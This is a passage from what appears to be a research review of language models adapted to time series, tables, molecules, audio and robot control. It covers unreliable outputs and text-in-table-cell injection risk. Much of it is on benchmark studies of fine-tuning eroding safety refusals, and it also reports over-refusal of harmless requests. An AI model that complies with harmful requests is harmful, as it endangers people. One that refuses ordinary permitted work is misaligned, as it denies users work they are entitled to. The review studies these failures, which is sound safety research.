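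These replies are called "refusals", but the model is not declining a harmful request. An evaluator who counted every unusable reply as a refusal would inflate the refusal rate.

In *MMTS-BENCH*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that ChatTime produced no valid outputs. Their benchmark has 2,424 questions about synthetic and real time series, and its standard prompt tells the model to put a single letter or number inside an answer tag. For the adapted models, the team reused the original developers' scripts.

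The reason ChatTime fails so badly is open to dispute. Sen and colleagues point out that it began as a base model and suggest that its instruction tuning did not cover multiple-choice questions with strict formats. But Yin and colleagues classify ChatTime's own set of questions as multiple choice, written from fixed templates. If they are right, ChatTime did train on multiple-choice questions, and the wording or layout was unfamiliar.

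Results from a third benchmark, *TSAQA* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fit that reading better. ChatTime scored 55.2% overall, including 70.4% on true-or-false questions about anomalies and 69.0% on multiple-choice classification, so it can clearly produce labels under some conditions. It scored only 4.6% on a puzzle that asks for four shuffled segments in the right order. A random order would put a quarter of them in the right place on average, so most of its replies there were probably unusable. Jing and colleagues list ChatTime among their instruction-tuned models but describe the tuning only for general language models, so ChatTime may or may not have trained on the benchmark's format first.

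The other adapted models in MMTS-Bench did answer, with mixed success. ChatTS (a different model from Chat-TS) attaches an encoder to Qwen2.5-14B. ITFormer answers questions about aircraft engines, and Yin and colleagues compare it with Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are percentages:

| Type of question | Qwen2.5-14B | ChatTS | Qwen2.5-7B | ITFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of synthetic series | 35 | 39 | 33 | 31 |
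| Analysis of real series | 53 | 50 | 44 | 33 |
| Finding the most similar series | 57 | 37 | 40 | 24 |
| Matching series with descriptions | 88 | 80 | 69 | 29 |
| Average | 55 | 49 | 45 | 31 |

Outside its own field, ITFormer scores close to chance, which is about 37.5% in the second row and 25% in the third and fourth. ChatTS scores below its source model on three of the four types. In the last row, its loss comes entirely from choosing a description to fit a series, where it scores 68% against 89% for Qwen2.5-14B. It does slightly better than Qwen2.5-14B at choosing a series to fit a description (91% against 87%).

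These gaps do not measure damage to language ability alone, because the Qwen models read the numbers as text while ChatTS and ITFormer receive them through an encoder. A poor score from ChatTS or ITFormer could come from the encoder as easily as from the retrained language model.

Unadapted models also give invalid replies. In Jing and colleagues' tests, the unadapted Llama 3.2-1B scored 5.4% on one set of four-option questions. *MMTA* (2026), a benchmark that counts unreadable replies separately from wrong ones, found that general InternVL3.5 models gave unreadable replies to 71–79% of the questions on AgiBot, a dataset with very long series. TimeOmni-v, another model in the comparison, gave no unreadable replies on any dataset. Evaluators therefore need to test the source model on the same questions before attributing invalid replies to adaptation.

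### Which failures would anyone notice?

The replies so far include sensible answers, answers forced into the trained format, and invalid outputs. A further test in MMTS-Bench produced plausible but wrong numbers, with no warning that they might be wrong.

ChatTS normally relies on a small program that calculates basic facts about the time series, such as its minimum, maximum and scale, and adds them to the prompt. Yin and colleagues switched this program off and asked for numerical answers. ChatTS still gave numbers, but the share within 10% of the correct value fell from 37% to 1%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at 39%, so those questions alone would not have revealed the drop.

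Seasonality questions were an exception, with 43% of the numerical answers close to correct before and 45% after. This is probably because ChatTS's encoder works on a rescaled version of the series. Rescaling preserves the length of a repeating cycle but removes the actual level of the values, which the model then cannot recover.

| Reply | Example | Would a user notice? | Would a program notice? |
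|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible answer | TxGemma-Predict describes the blood-brain barrier | Nothing is wrong | A program that expects (A) or (B) would reject it |
| Answer forced into the trained format | TxGemma-Predict replies "(B)" to an open question | Usually, unless the letter can pass for "yes" | No, if it accepts (A) or (B) |
| Invalid output | ChatTime returns a number when the question requires a letter | Yes | Yes, if it checks the format |
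| Plausible number without a warning | ChatTS without its statistics program | Only by checking the data | Only by calculating the value independently |

The same behaviour can belong in a different row when the question changes. If a model answers a true-or-false question with a number copied from the series, the reply is plainly invalid. The same number would pass any format check as an answer to "What was the highest reading?", but it could easily be wrong.

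Models that can output only numbers, such as GPT4TS and Time-LLM, always fall into the last row when given an unsuitable request. So does a classifier built on ESM-2, which returned scores for a sentence about a dog.

A strict format check can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Found in Conversation*, two of the original models often broke the syntax required for one task, so the checker rejected some answers whose meaning was correct.

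### Chat templates and rarely trained tokens

Most chat models use a template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens around each message. Google's *Model documentation* for TxGemma describes the template for the Chat version: one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the model's turn, where it starts writing. Google says users must follow this template in conversation. The Predict version, by contrast, "expects a narrow form of prompting", and its example prompt has no turn markers and ends with "Answer:".

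Such markers matter because training raises the probability of a good answer only in the contexts that appear in the data. If every good answer in training followed the marker for the model's turn, the model was never directly taught to answer without it. Given a question without the marker, it may still answer, as Predict did, or it may continue the user's text or produce the most common output from its training.

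*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) reports that ChatTS, a time-series model, takes one special placeholder for each channel of data, and that the model's own software processes the raw values. A user who typed the readings into the message would bypass the encoder, and the model would receive input in a layout quite unlike its training data.

Models may also have trouble with tokens that rarely appeared in the training answers. Each training step raises the correct token's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to the probability the model gives that token. Training on answers that consist only of letters and numbers therefore keeps lowering the scores of the words a model would need to say that a question makes no sense.

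If a model stores its input embeddings separately from its output layer, the training loss changes a token's input embedding only when that token appears in the input. A word missing from the new data keeps its old embedding while the layers that process it change. A newly added token that rarely appears stays close to its arbitrary starting value. In ChatTime, this could affect the value tokens at the far ends of the range, which represent readings well outside the known part of a series.

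This explanation follows from how training works, but the tests above do not check it. The nearest evidence comes from text models. *ORDER* (2026) studied instruction-tuned models that were trained further on documents about an invented world. In one family of models, ordinary next-token training cut IFEval scores by 17 to 18 points, which the paper attributes to the new text displacing patterns for following formats. Replacing some of the embeddings instead left scores in that family within 2 points of the original, but did considerably more harm to Mistral. Changing embeddings can therefore damage the ability to keep to a format, though how much depends on the model.

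### Pipelines that accept any well-formed answer

A person in a conversation can question a strange reply, but many adapted models run in automated pipelines, where a program reads the output and passes it on.

TxGemma's documentation shows how such a pipeline can hide a problem. Google's example code for predictions stops the model after eight tokens, which is enough for "(B)" or "788" but would cut off an objection after a few words. When the model predicts a quantity, the evaluation software converts its whole number back into real units, so a meaningless 788 would look like an ordinary measurement. Wang and colleagues estimate that the largest model could process about 600,000 samples a day on 64 chips, far too many for anyone to read.

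The possible harm is inferred from these facts rather than drawn from a documented incident. Suppose one molecule in a thousand reaches the model as a damaged SMILES string, perhaps because a database cut it short. At full speed, the model would receive 600 bad inputs a day. If it gives each of them a number between 0 and 1000, a check of the output format will catch none of them, and some may rank among the most promising candidates.

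Checking the output's subject matter has limits too. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes a filter that judges whether a chatbot's reply belongs to its intended subject without looking at the question. A tax chatbot's filter might accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often a person should shower, because it is also a normal answer to a question about tax reports. It is even harder to infer the question from a number between 0 and 1000.

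Checks on the input are more promising. Chemistry software can test whether a SMILES string describes a possible molecule before it reaches the model, and a few lines of code can calculate a maximum or an average directly. Developers can also allow the model to reply that it can't answer a question. The prompts in *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time series, allow the reply "Cannot be determined from the series shown" and include an example of a question for which it is correct. A program can easily recognise that sentence, but it helps only if the model uses it when it should, and a model with a strong tendency to produce numbers may not.

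### Free text inside tables and records

Tables often contain text that the pipeline's owner didn't write, such as customer comments, product descriptions or clinical notes. A model like Tabula-8B receives the whole row as sentences, in the same stream of tokens as the instruction to predict a value, and nothing reliably marks where the instruction ends and the data begins. A cell containing text worded like a command could therefore influence the prediction, whether someone put it there on purpose or by accident.

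This too is an inference from the design, because none of the tests above measured it on an adapted model. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that misleading sentences made language models' forecasts worse, but those sentences contained no commands and the models had not been adapted.

The effect would depend on what the model can output. In Time-LLM, stray text could change only the forecast. With Tabula-8B, the most likely result is a different label, because the model was trained to produce little else. A model that keeps more of its ability to follow instructions, such as TxGemma-Chat, might be easier to divert into an unrelated task. Keeping language ability could increase the risk of diversion even as it makes other failures easier to notice.

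### Health and industrial uses

ChatTime frequently gave invalid replies on every dataset in Sen and colleagues' tests except the one medical dataset, which contained heart-rate recordings from newborns in intensive care. Software that checked only the format would have found little wrong with its replies on that dataset, but ChatTime was only 54% accurate at judging whether a description fitted a recording, barely better than chance. It scored 73% on the four-way version of the task, so doing well on one question about the recordings does not guarantee doing well on another.

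The industrial example is ITFormer, whose accuracy fell to about the level of guessing on questions that weren't about aircraft engines. A factory that used such a model on its pumps might assume that fluent or correctly formatted answers were as reliable as those about engines.

These benchmark results support Google's advice in TxGemma's documentation, though they do not show that anyone has been harmed. Google tells developers to validate each application on data that represent its intended setting, including patients' age, sex and condition and the type of scanner. If people can question the model in words, the validation data should also include the questions they are likely to ask, in the wording they would use.

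## Do they still refuse harmful requests made in words?

An adapted model may answer a harmful request because it lost its tendency to refuse or because it never had one. Models adapted from base models had no safety training to lose, whereas those adapted from chat models usually start out refusing harmful requests, a tendency that further training can weaken. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to give the same harmful requests to the adapted model and its source.

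### Which adapted models had refusals to lose?

The best evidence on models that refused harmful requests before adaptation comes from audio. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three models that accept speech, two of which appear in the table.

| Adapted model | Source model | Did it have refusals to lose? | Refusal test |
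|---|---|---|---|
| Tabula-8B (tables) | Llama 3-8B, base | No safety training | None found |
| ChatTime (time series) | Llama 2-7B, base | No safety training | None found |
| TxGemma-Predict (molecules, proteins) | Gemma 2, base | No safety training | Mentioned, without results in the main text |
| TxGemma-Chat (the same, plus general instructions) | Gemma 2, base | Not from its source, but the general instructions may have added some | Mentioned, without results in the main text |
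| Deng and colleagues' table models | Mistral, OLMo and Phi 3, instruction-tuned | Possibly | None found |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Yes, it refused 480 of 520 harmful requests | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (audio) | Qwen2.5-7B | Yes, it refused 519 of 520 | Yes |

The "possibly" is there because the word "Instruct" in a model's name does not show that it also had safety training.

Literature searches found no test of whether language models adapted to time series, tables or sensor signals still refuse harmful requests made in words. The searches were not exhaustive, so such a test may exist. For now, any estimate of how often these models refuse is inferred from other kinds of model.

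Wang and colleagues come closest to reporting a test. They say they ran "assurance evaluations" on their TxGemma models, as Google had done for Gemma 3, to check that the models follow safety policies. The paper's main text does not give the requests, the scores or the versions tested, and Google's model documentation reports no safety results either.

The same paper does describe one refusal of a harmless request. When a user asked TxGemma-Chat to explain its prediction about whether a clinical trial would win approval, it declined and pointed the user to other sources. It complied once the prompt told it to write its reasoning before the final answer. So a model made from a base model can learn to refuse during adaptation, in this case presumably from the general instructions in the training mixture.

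### Direct tests on molecule models

*SafeMol* (2026) measures how two molecule models, Omni-Mol v2 and ReactXT, respond to harmful requests before and after added safety training. It counts attempts to carry out a request separately from successes.

The safety training cut Omni-Mol v2's attempt rate on harmful requests by 50 percentage points with one kind of input and by 90 points with another, so before the training it must have attempted at least half of the requests with the first and at least nine-tenths with the second. Its success rate fell by 38 and 66 points. ReactXT's attempt rate fell by 74 and 34 points, but its success rate was low, so it seems to have attempted more requests than it could fulfill.

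These figures show that adapted models can fail to refuse harmful requests. They are weaker evidence that adaptation removed the refusals, because showing that would require comparing each model with the one it was adapted from. Like the molecule models, GPT-4o, a general chat model with safety training, often complied. It attempted 64% of the harmful requests and succeeded at 36%.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct never successfully answered a harmful request, so it would rank as the best model in the comparison on that test alone. But it also refused 37% of harmless requests by one of the paper's measures and 100% by another, and it was nearly useless for work on molecules.

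### Harmless training weakens refusals in text models

The idea that ordinary fine-tuning can damage refusals goes back to Qi and colleagues in 2023. According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), they found that a few adversarial examples could undo a model's safety training, and that refusals also weakened after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of harmless instructions. Later researchers saw similar losses in models specialised for biomedicine, finance and law.

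Fine-tuning can weaken refusals very quickly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments on Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps on standard instruction data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports fine-tuning all the weights of several safety-trained models on only 100 harmless examples. Even when the examples were chosen so that their updates conflicted least with safety, more than 52% of harmful requests succeeded afterwards. Random examples weakened safety more in the main comparison. The paper concludes that such conflict worsens the loss of safety, but that ordinary drift during fine-tuning is enough to cause it.

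Alpaca consists of requests and helpful answers, so training on it may simply teach a model to comply. Training on data that look less like a conversation is a better guide to how models adapted to non-linguistic data behave. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded more often after Llama 2 and Mistral models were trained on grade-school maths, film-review sentiment or code. However, the paper's link for Llama 2 leads to the base version, which Meta released without safety training. Unless the researchers added safety training first, the Llama 2 result is weak evidence of lost refusals.

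It is not clear whether less familiar data, such as electricity readings, would weaken refusals less. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that refusals are lost too suddenly to fit a simple model in which fine-tuning moves the weights in random directions, and that the losses do not depend on how closely the new data resemble the data used to train refusals. In the simple model, the weights would rarely move in the few directions that matter for refusal, so refusals should fade slowly, and mainly when the two sets of data are similar. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety-training data among the causes that other researchers have proposed. Training on electricity readings should be fairly safe if the loss depends on similarity, but not if ordinary drift in the weights is enough to cause it.

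### Typical and worst results for audio models

Roh and colleagues studied three audio models, Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. These models resemble encoder-based time-series models such as TsLLM, but take in sound instead of a numerical signal. The first two were built from Qwen2.5-7B, as was TsLLM.

Roh and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA on four collections of harmless audio, except for Kimi-Audio, which they fine-tuned on only three. They kept the encoders frozen. To test refusals, they converted two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and SafetyBench, into synthetic speech, then used another model to judge whether each written reply was harmful.

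The next table shows the share of AdvBench requests that received a harmful answer after training on SD-QA, a collection of spoken questions. The middle columns are for randomly chosen portions. The last column gives a result from the high end of the range for portions the researchers selected deliberately.

| Model | Before | Random quarter | Random half | Random three-quarters | Selected portion, high end |
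|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 2.88% | 32.69% | 87.12% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 18.27% | 24.62% | 32.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 12.31% | 10.96% | 37.69% |

The random portions are the better guide to what an ordinary developer would see. Training on them made the models more compliant in 15 of 18 comparisons across both sets of harmful requests. The median harmful-answer rate after training was about 12% on AdvBench and 22% on SafetyBench, where the three models' rates had been between 3% and 14% before training.

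The 87.12% result means that Kimi-Audio's harmful answers rose from 24 to 453 out of 520 AdvBench requests. This increase is real but unrepresentative. The same fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to only 26.30% of SafetyBench requests, up from 14.16%. When the researchers applied the same selection method to half of SD-QA instead of a quarter, the AdvBench figure was 27.50%. Kimi-Audio's results on random portions also vary widely, from 2.88% to 32.69%, which suggests that repeated runs could differ a good deal.

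For Qwen2.5-Omni, even portions of the data chosen to do as little damage as possible increased harmful answers in 11 of 12 comparisons. This supports the view that ordinary drift can be enough to increase harmful answers in at least some models.

This evidence applies only partly to sensor data. SD-QA consists of spoken questions with answers, so the models were still learning to respond to language. An electrocardiogram contains no words, so nobody can hide a harmful request in one as they can in a recording of speech. But the instruction data for time-series models also consist of requests that the model always fulfils, which could teach the same general readiness to comply.

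### Did the models still recognise harm?

Roh and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it. To study this, they looked for a "refusal direction" in the internal state of each layer. They averaged the states for requests that the original model refused, averaged those for requests it answered, and subtracted:

r = mean(h | refused) − mean(h | answered)

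Here h is the layer's state at the last token of the input. Projecting a new state onto r, scaled to length 1, shows how strongly the model leans towards refusal at that layer. After fine-tuning on audio, this signal collapsed in layers 20 to 26 of Audio Flamingo 3's 28 layers, and it collapsed more in versions that gave more harmful answers. The signal also weakened in Qwen2.5-Omni.

The Qwen2.5-Omni measurement is weak because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests. Its "answered" average is therefore a single example, and the direction may reflect that request's subject as much as refusal. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40, so its measurement is more reliable.

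The claim that the models still recognised harm is less well supported than the claim that they refused less. Freezing the encoder means the same recording still produces the same vectors, but recognising a request as harmful presumably happens in the language model's layers, which LoRA changed. A test in which a written instruction to refuse harmful requests cut harmful answers to almost zero is better evidence. The models could evidently still refuse, but a model that refused everything under that instruction would get the same score, so the score alone does not show that they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

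### Why are refusals so easy to lose?

One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* both summarise research to this effect. A language model continues what it has already written, so a reply that opens with "I cannot" tends to become a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" tends to become an answer.

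A small change in the scores of a reply's first tokens can switch the whole reply between refusal and compliance, even if the model has lost no knowledge of what is harmful. Similarly, a general rise in digit scores can make a model answer an English prompt with a digit. Training a time-series model on thousands of answers that begin "The series shows" could plausibly cause such a shift in first-token scores, but none of these studies measured one.

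In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) blame the stock wording of refusals. They gave two chat models 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the replies. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of the replies to ordinary instructions but more than 20% of those to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

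In one experiment, a model was trained to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a refusal written for that request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and also gave them in response to new harmful requests. In that respect, learning a fixed refusal looks much like memorising an arbitrary sentence.

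The model also assigned low probability to stock refusals, with a loss of 6.74 against 1.23 for tailored refusals. If those losses are per-token averages, as is usual, the typical token probabilities were about 0.1% and 29%. The gradient, which determines how far a training step moves the weights, was eight times as large for the stock refusal as for tailored ones. Zhang and colleagues infer that stock refusals are a narrow behavior that is quick to learn and easy to overwrite.

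Their own results support this only in part. They trained three models to refuse, continued with harmless data, and measured the share of AdvBench requests that received a harmful answer:

| Safety examples and model | Formulaic refusals, before → after harmless training | Tailored refusals, before → after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer, Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 29% → 59% |
| SorryBench, Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 11% → 70% |
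| BeaverTails, third model | 42% → 80% | 35% → 61% |

Every model ended up safer with tailored refusals than with formulaic ones. But in the first two rows, harmless training increased harmful answers by about as much with tailored refusals as with formulaic ones (30 points against 26, and 60 against 63). Much of the advantage was there before the harmless training began. The wording of refusals matters, but it can't be the main reason these models lost them.

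To find where refusal sits in the network, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of a safety-trained model into a less safe model of the same design. They used 30 AdvBench requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In one pair of models, copying all the feed-forward networks restored refusal on 27 requests, while copying all the attention weights restored it on 10. In the other pair, the numbers were 17 and 0. When they copied feed-forward networks four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 did best in all six combinations of model pair and test set.

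This does not necessarily contradict the collapse that Roh and colleagues saw in layers 20 to 26, because Zong and colleagues moved weights, whereas Roh and colleagues measured a signal passing through the network. Changing a weight in layer 8 can alter the signal in every later layer, so a weak signal in layer 20 does not show that the damage occurred there.

If refusal does depend heavily on a few middle layers, retraining every weight, as TimeBraid and TsLLM do, puts it at risk. OpenTSLM's frozen version is more likely to keep its source model's refusals, at least when the prompt contains no signal.

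Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked how the internal structure behind refusals moves during fine-tuning. They describe refusal with k directions instead of one, collected in a matrix B₀ for the original model and Bₜ for the model after t steps:

drift = 1 − (1/k) · ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖*

The last term adds up the overlaps between the two sets of directions. Drift is 0 if the sets span the same space and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, drift rose steadily during training, harmful requests activated the original directions less, and more attacks succeeded. But the training data were ten harmful examples, so the experiment shows what happens inside a model when someone is trying to remove its refusals. It is not yet known whether harmless numerical data produce the same pattern.

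### Science models compared with general models

Models specialised for science offer another comparison, although they are trained mostly on text. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) tested four science models and three general ones on part of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Type | Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | Cybercrime and intrusion |
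|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | General | 0% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | General | 4% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | General | 14% | 53% |
| Darwin1.5-7B | Science | 14% | 6% |
| Galactica-120B | Science | 56% | 17% |
| FORGE-L | Science | 70% | 17% |
| SciGLM-6B | Science | 92% | 39% |

On chemical and biological requests, the science models averaged 58% and the general models 6%. On cybercrime requests, the science models averaged 20% and the general models 37%. If missing refusals were the only difference, the science models should have done worse on both kinds of request. Herron and colleagues suggest that Darwin and Galactica may lack the knowledge of computer intrusion needed to give a harmful answer.

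The samples are small. The percentages imply 28 chemical and biological requests and 27 about cybercrime, so Claude's 4% is a single answer. The general models also date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The test doesn't compare the same models before and after adaptation. Galactica and FORGE were trained on scientific text from the start, and Darwin was built from the original LLaMA-7B, a base model, so their high rates probably reflect missing safety training more than refusals lost during adaptation.

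In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a much larger test of 3,000 requests in six sciences. They tested 26 models and described the open models specialised for a domain as "markedly underaligned". General models also did badly. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses to 84.9% of requests, and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%. The researchers made the test hard by using smaller models to find requests that could elicit harmful answers, so these rates don't predict how the models respond to everyday misuse.

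### When refusals survive, and when the model is too damaged to help

Adaptation sometimes leaves refusals intact or even strengthens them. When Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 on transcripts of a quarter of the SD-QA recordings, harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 7.69% to 2.12%. Training on the recordings themselves instead raised the rate to 20.19%. Qwen2.5-Omni gave more harmful answers after training on the transcripts (16.35%) than after training on the audio (9.42%). The same words can therefore affect refusals differently depending on whether the model receives them as text or audio and on how it processes them.

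The type of answer in the training data also affects compliance. One of the four audio collections, MELD, trains models to reason step by step before they answer. After training on it, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni became less compliant on SafetyBench, and their compliance on AdvBench rose less than it did after training on the other data. In some cases, a model began to comply with a harmful request but changed course as it reasoned. Time-series models that write out a rationale, such as OpenTSLM, might benefit in the same way, but the audio results are only a reason to test this.

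A model can also give few harmful answers because it is too damaged to give any useful answer. The robot models that produced only "murmuring" when asked a question would pass a test that counts harmful replies, and they would be little help to anyone seeking instructions for a weapon. Darwin may be a milder case. It gave harmful answers to chemical and biological requests exactly as often as Llama 4 Scout did. But on multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry, without examples in the prompt, Darwin scored 16% and Scout scored 50%, where guessing would be expected to score 25%.

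The HarmBench scoring counted 70% of FORGE's replies to chemical and biological requests as harmful. Yet FORGE scored only 12% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, or 27% with two solved examples, which is about chance. A high rate of harmful answers therefore does not measure how much real danger a model adds, because a model can comply with harmful requests and still contain little relevant knowledge. A specialised model that converses poorly is not necessarily safe either, because it might still design a harmful molecule or protein.

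An evaluator could separate these cases by sorting replies into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and unusable output. Including harmless requests would also catch a model that refuses everything. The test should also include the kind of data the model was adapted to. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned an image-accepting model, Gemma 3 4B, on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. They then scored its replies to unrelated prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. With LoRA at rank 8, the model averaged 1 on text-only prompts, which looks normal, but 39 on prompts with an image.

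Those training data were harmful, so the numbers do not apply to ordinary adaptation. Still, the difference between the two tests suggests that a model that reads sensor signals might refuse a harmful request typed on its own but answer the same request when a heart recording accompanies it.

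## What does refusal mean when the output is an action, a sequence or a number?

A chat model can decline a request in words, but a robot model that outputs only motor commands cannot, nor can a forecaster or a model that writes only amino acids. To measure refusal in such models, researchers first have to decide which movement, sequence or number counts as a refusal. The model must be able to produce that output, and the output should not have another meaning. A forecast of zero electricity use for a factory fails the second condition, because the factory may really use none if it closes.

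| Output | What could count as a refusal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Robot movement | Holding still, or approaching and then withdrawing | A clumsy or confused robot also fails to act |
| Robot movement plus a reserved token | The reserved token | The model may use it too readily |
| Region of an image | An empty answer or agreed placeholder coordinates | Other software has to recognise the placeholder |
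| Forecast | A "missing" value | It looks the same as a gap in the data |
| Protein or molecule | An empty sequence | It looks the same as a failed attempt |

The last two rows are inferences from how these models work. Nearly all the evidence below comes from robot models and models that mark regions in images.

*RationalVLA* (2025) describes a robot model with a reserved token for rejecting instructions that do not fit the scene. *VLN-NF* (2026), which tests navigation models on instructions to find objects that do not exist, reports that simply adding a "not found" action can make a model give up too early.

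*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists kinds of instructions a robot should abstain from following, for example because an object is missing, the requirements contradict each other or the requested state already exists. In these cases the robot has no sensible action to take. Harmful requests are different, because the robot can often carry them out.

### Paired scenes that need the same movement

A robot that fails to push a fork into a power socket may be refusing the task or may be unable to do it. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with pairs of simulated scenes that require the same skill. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the unsafe version. The layout and movement match as closely as possible, so a robot that succeeds at the safe version should be physically capable of the unsafe one.

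The software records how far the robot gets in each run:

- **Attempt:** the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object.
- **Commit:** the gripper or the object it carries reaches a critical position, such as the space just above a stove, from which the harm is about to happen. The robot does not need a firm grip.
- **Success:** the robot completes the task, which in an unsafe scene means that it completes the hazard.

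Each stage counts only if the previous one has occurred. A robot that never reaches the attempt stage has held still or stayed away, while one that reaches it but never commits may have approached and then declined.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four robot models (OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, NORA and π0) on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more unsafe ones. One unsafe task was to put something harmful, such as a battery, into a drink. The four models completed it in 0 to 2% of runs early in training, and in 5%, 18%, 27% and 34% by the end. The early rates were probably low because the models lacked skill, since they were still poor at the safe tasks too.

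Averaged over ten pairs of tasks, the fully trained π0 succeeded in 36% of safe runs and 33% of unsafe ones. OpenVLA-OFT would be the safest of the four models if judged only by unsafe tasks, of which it completed about 6%, but it completed only 7% of the safe tasks.

Comparing how often models reach the commit stage reveals more of these false impressions. When the task was to insert an object into an outlet, NORA completed the hazardous action slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but reached the commit stage much more often (62% against 46%). Its lower completion rate therefore reflects more failures after it began, rather than more refusals.

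The stage a model reaches does not always show whether it refused. π0 reached the commit stage in 35% of runs on the safe version of a microwave task but in 11% when the object was an egg, and NORA's rate fell from 48% to 8%. The models might have retained some knowledge that eggs burst in microwaves, or they might have handled an unfamiliar object badly, and either could explain these results.

### Adding examples of refusal

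Chen and colleagues then mixed in an equal number of refusal demonstrations. In each, the robot receives an unsafe instruction, begins to approach, and returns to its resting position before it reaches the commit stage. These demonstrations give the model a way to refuse through movement.

They tested π0 on a real robot arm, both with and without this training, in 100 trials per instruction. For safety, a soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip was disconnected from the mains and the cigarette was unlit. The figures are percentages of trials in which the arm completed the task:

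| Task | Safe, trained on safe tasks only | Unsafe, trained on safe tasks only | Safe, with refusal examples | Unsafe, with refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaners | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discarding valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
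| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

With refusal examples, the arm completed two hazards in 500 trials, and its average success on safe tasks did not fall. The hazard count includes only completed ones, so it does not show how far the arm went before it stopped, but the simulation results do. In simulation, π0's commit rate on unsafe tasks fell from 61% to 6%, which is much better evidence of refusal than a fall in completed hazards.

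However, the failures that remained in simulation were concentrated in pairs whose two versions looked or sounded alike, such as handing an object to a baby. Failures almost disappeared for hazards with distinctive objects, such as outlets and stoves. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training had partly taught the models to match surface features instead of judging danger. The real arm completed none of the unsafe baby trials after refusal training, so it did not show this weakness. Testing hazards that are absent from the refusal examples would show more clearly what the models had learned.

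In another test, the robot model was unchanged, but a separate vision-language model checked each task and could hold the arm still. The separate model caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away valuables. This kind of refusal depends entirely on what the separate model recognises as harmful.

### Failing at a task is not refusing it

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) studied this problem using instructions that cannot be carried out. They altered simulated household tasks so that the instruction contradicted itself, named an absent object, misdescribed the scene or asked for something physically impossible. They compared each run with one in which the same robot model started from the same position but received the valid instruction.

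All eight models completed the original task less often when the instruction was invalid. OpenVLA's rate fell most, from 78.7% to 22.5%, which could look like a strong tendency to refuse. To check, Hou and colleagues took only the cases where a model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the invalid one, and measured what the arm did:

approach ratio = (distance by which the gripper closed in on the target, invalid run) / (same distance, valid run)

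movement reduction = 1 − (average strength of movement, invalid run) / (same average, valid run)

A robot that stood still would score 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second. The eight models averaged between 0.59 and 0.74 on the first, and between 0.13 and 0.37 on the second. In many of these failures the arm was still heading for the original target. Hou and colleagues call this pattern "Failed Persistence", but note that the failures varied widely and not all fit it.

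They also point out that the first 20 actions closely resembled those in the valid run, with average similarity between 0.65 and 0.85. This is weaker evidence. The score is e^(−d/10), where d is the average distance in centimetres between the two paths. If the arm in the valid run moved 10 cm in a straight line, an arm that never moved would be at most 5 cm away on average and still score at least 0.6.

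Hou and colleagues argue that evidence of refusal requires that the model can do the task and that it suppresses the whole pattern of behaviour leading to it. Adding an instruction to check the premises first did not reliably produce such refusal. For one model, π0-FAST, the added instruction reduced completions under invalid instructions by 20.8 points but also reduced success on valid tasks by 38.8 points.

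### Robots that start without being asked

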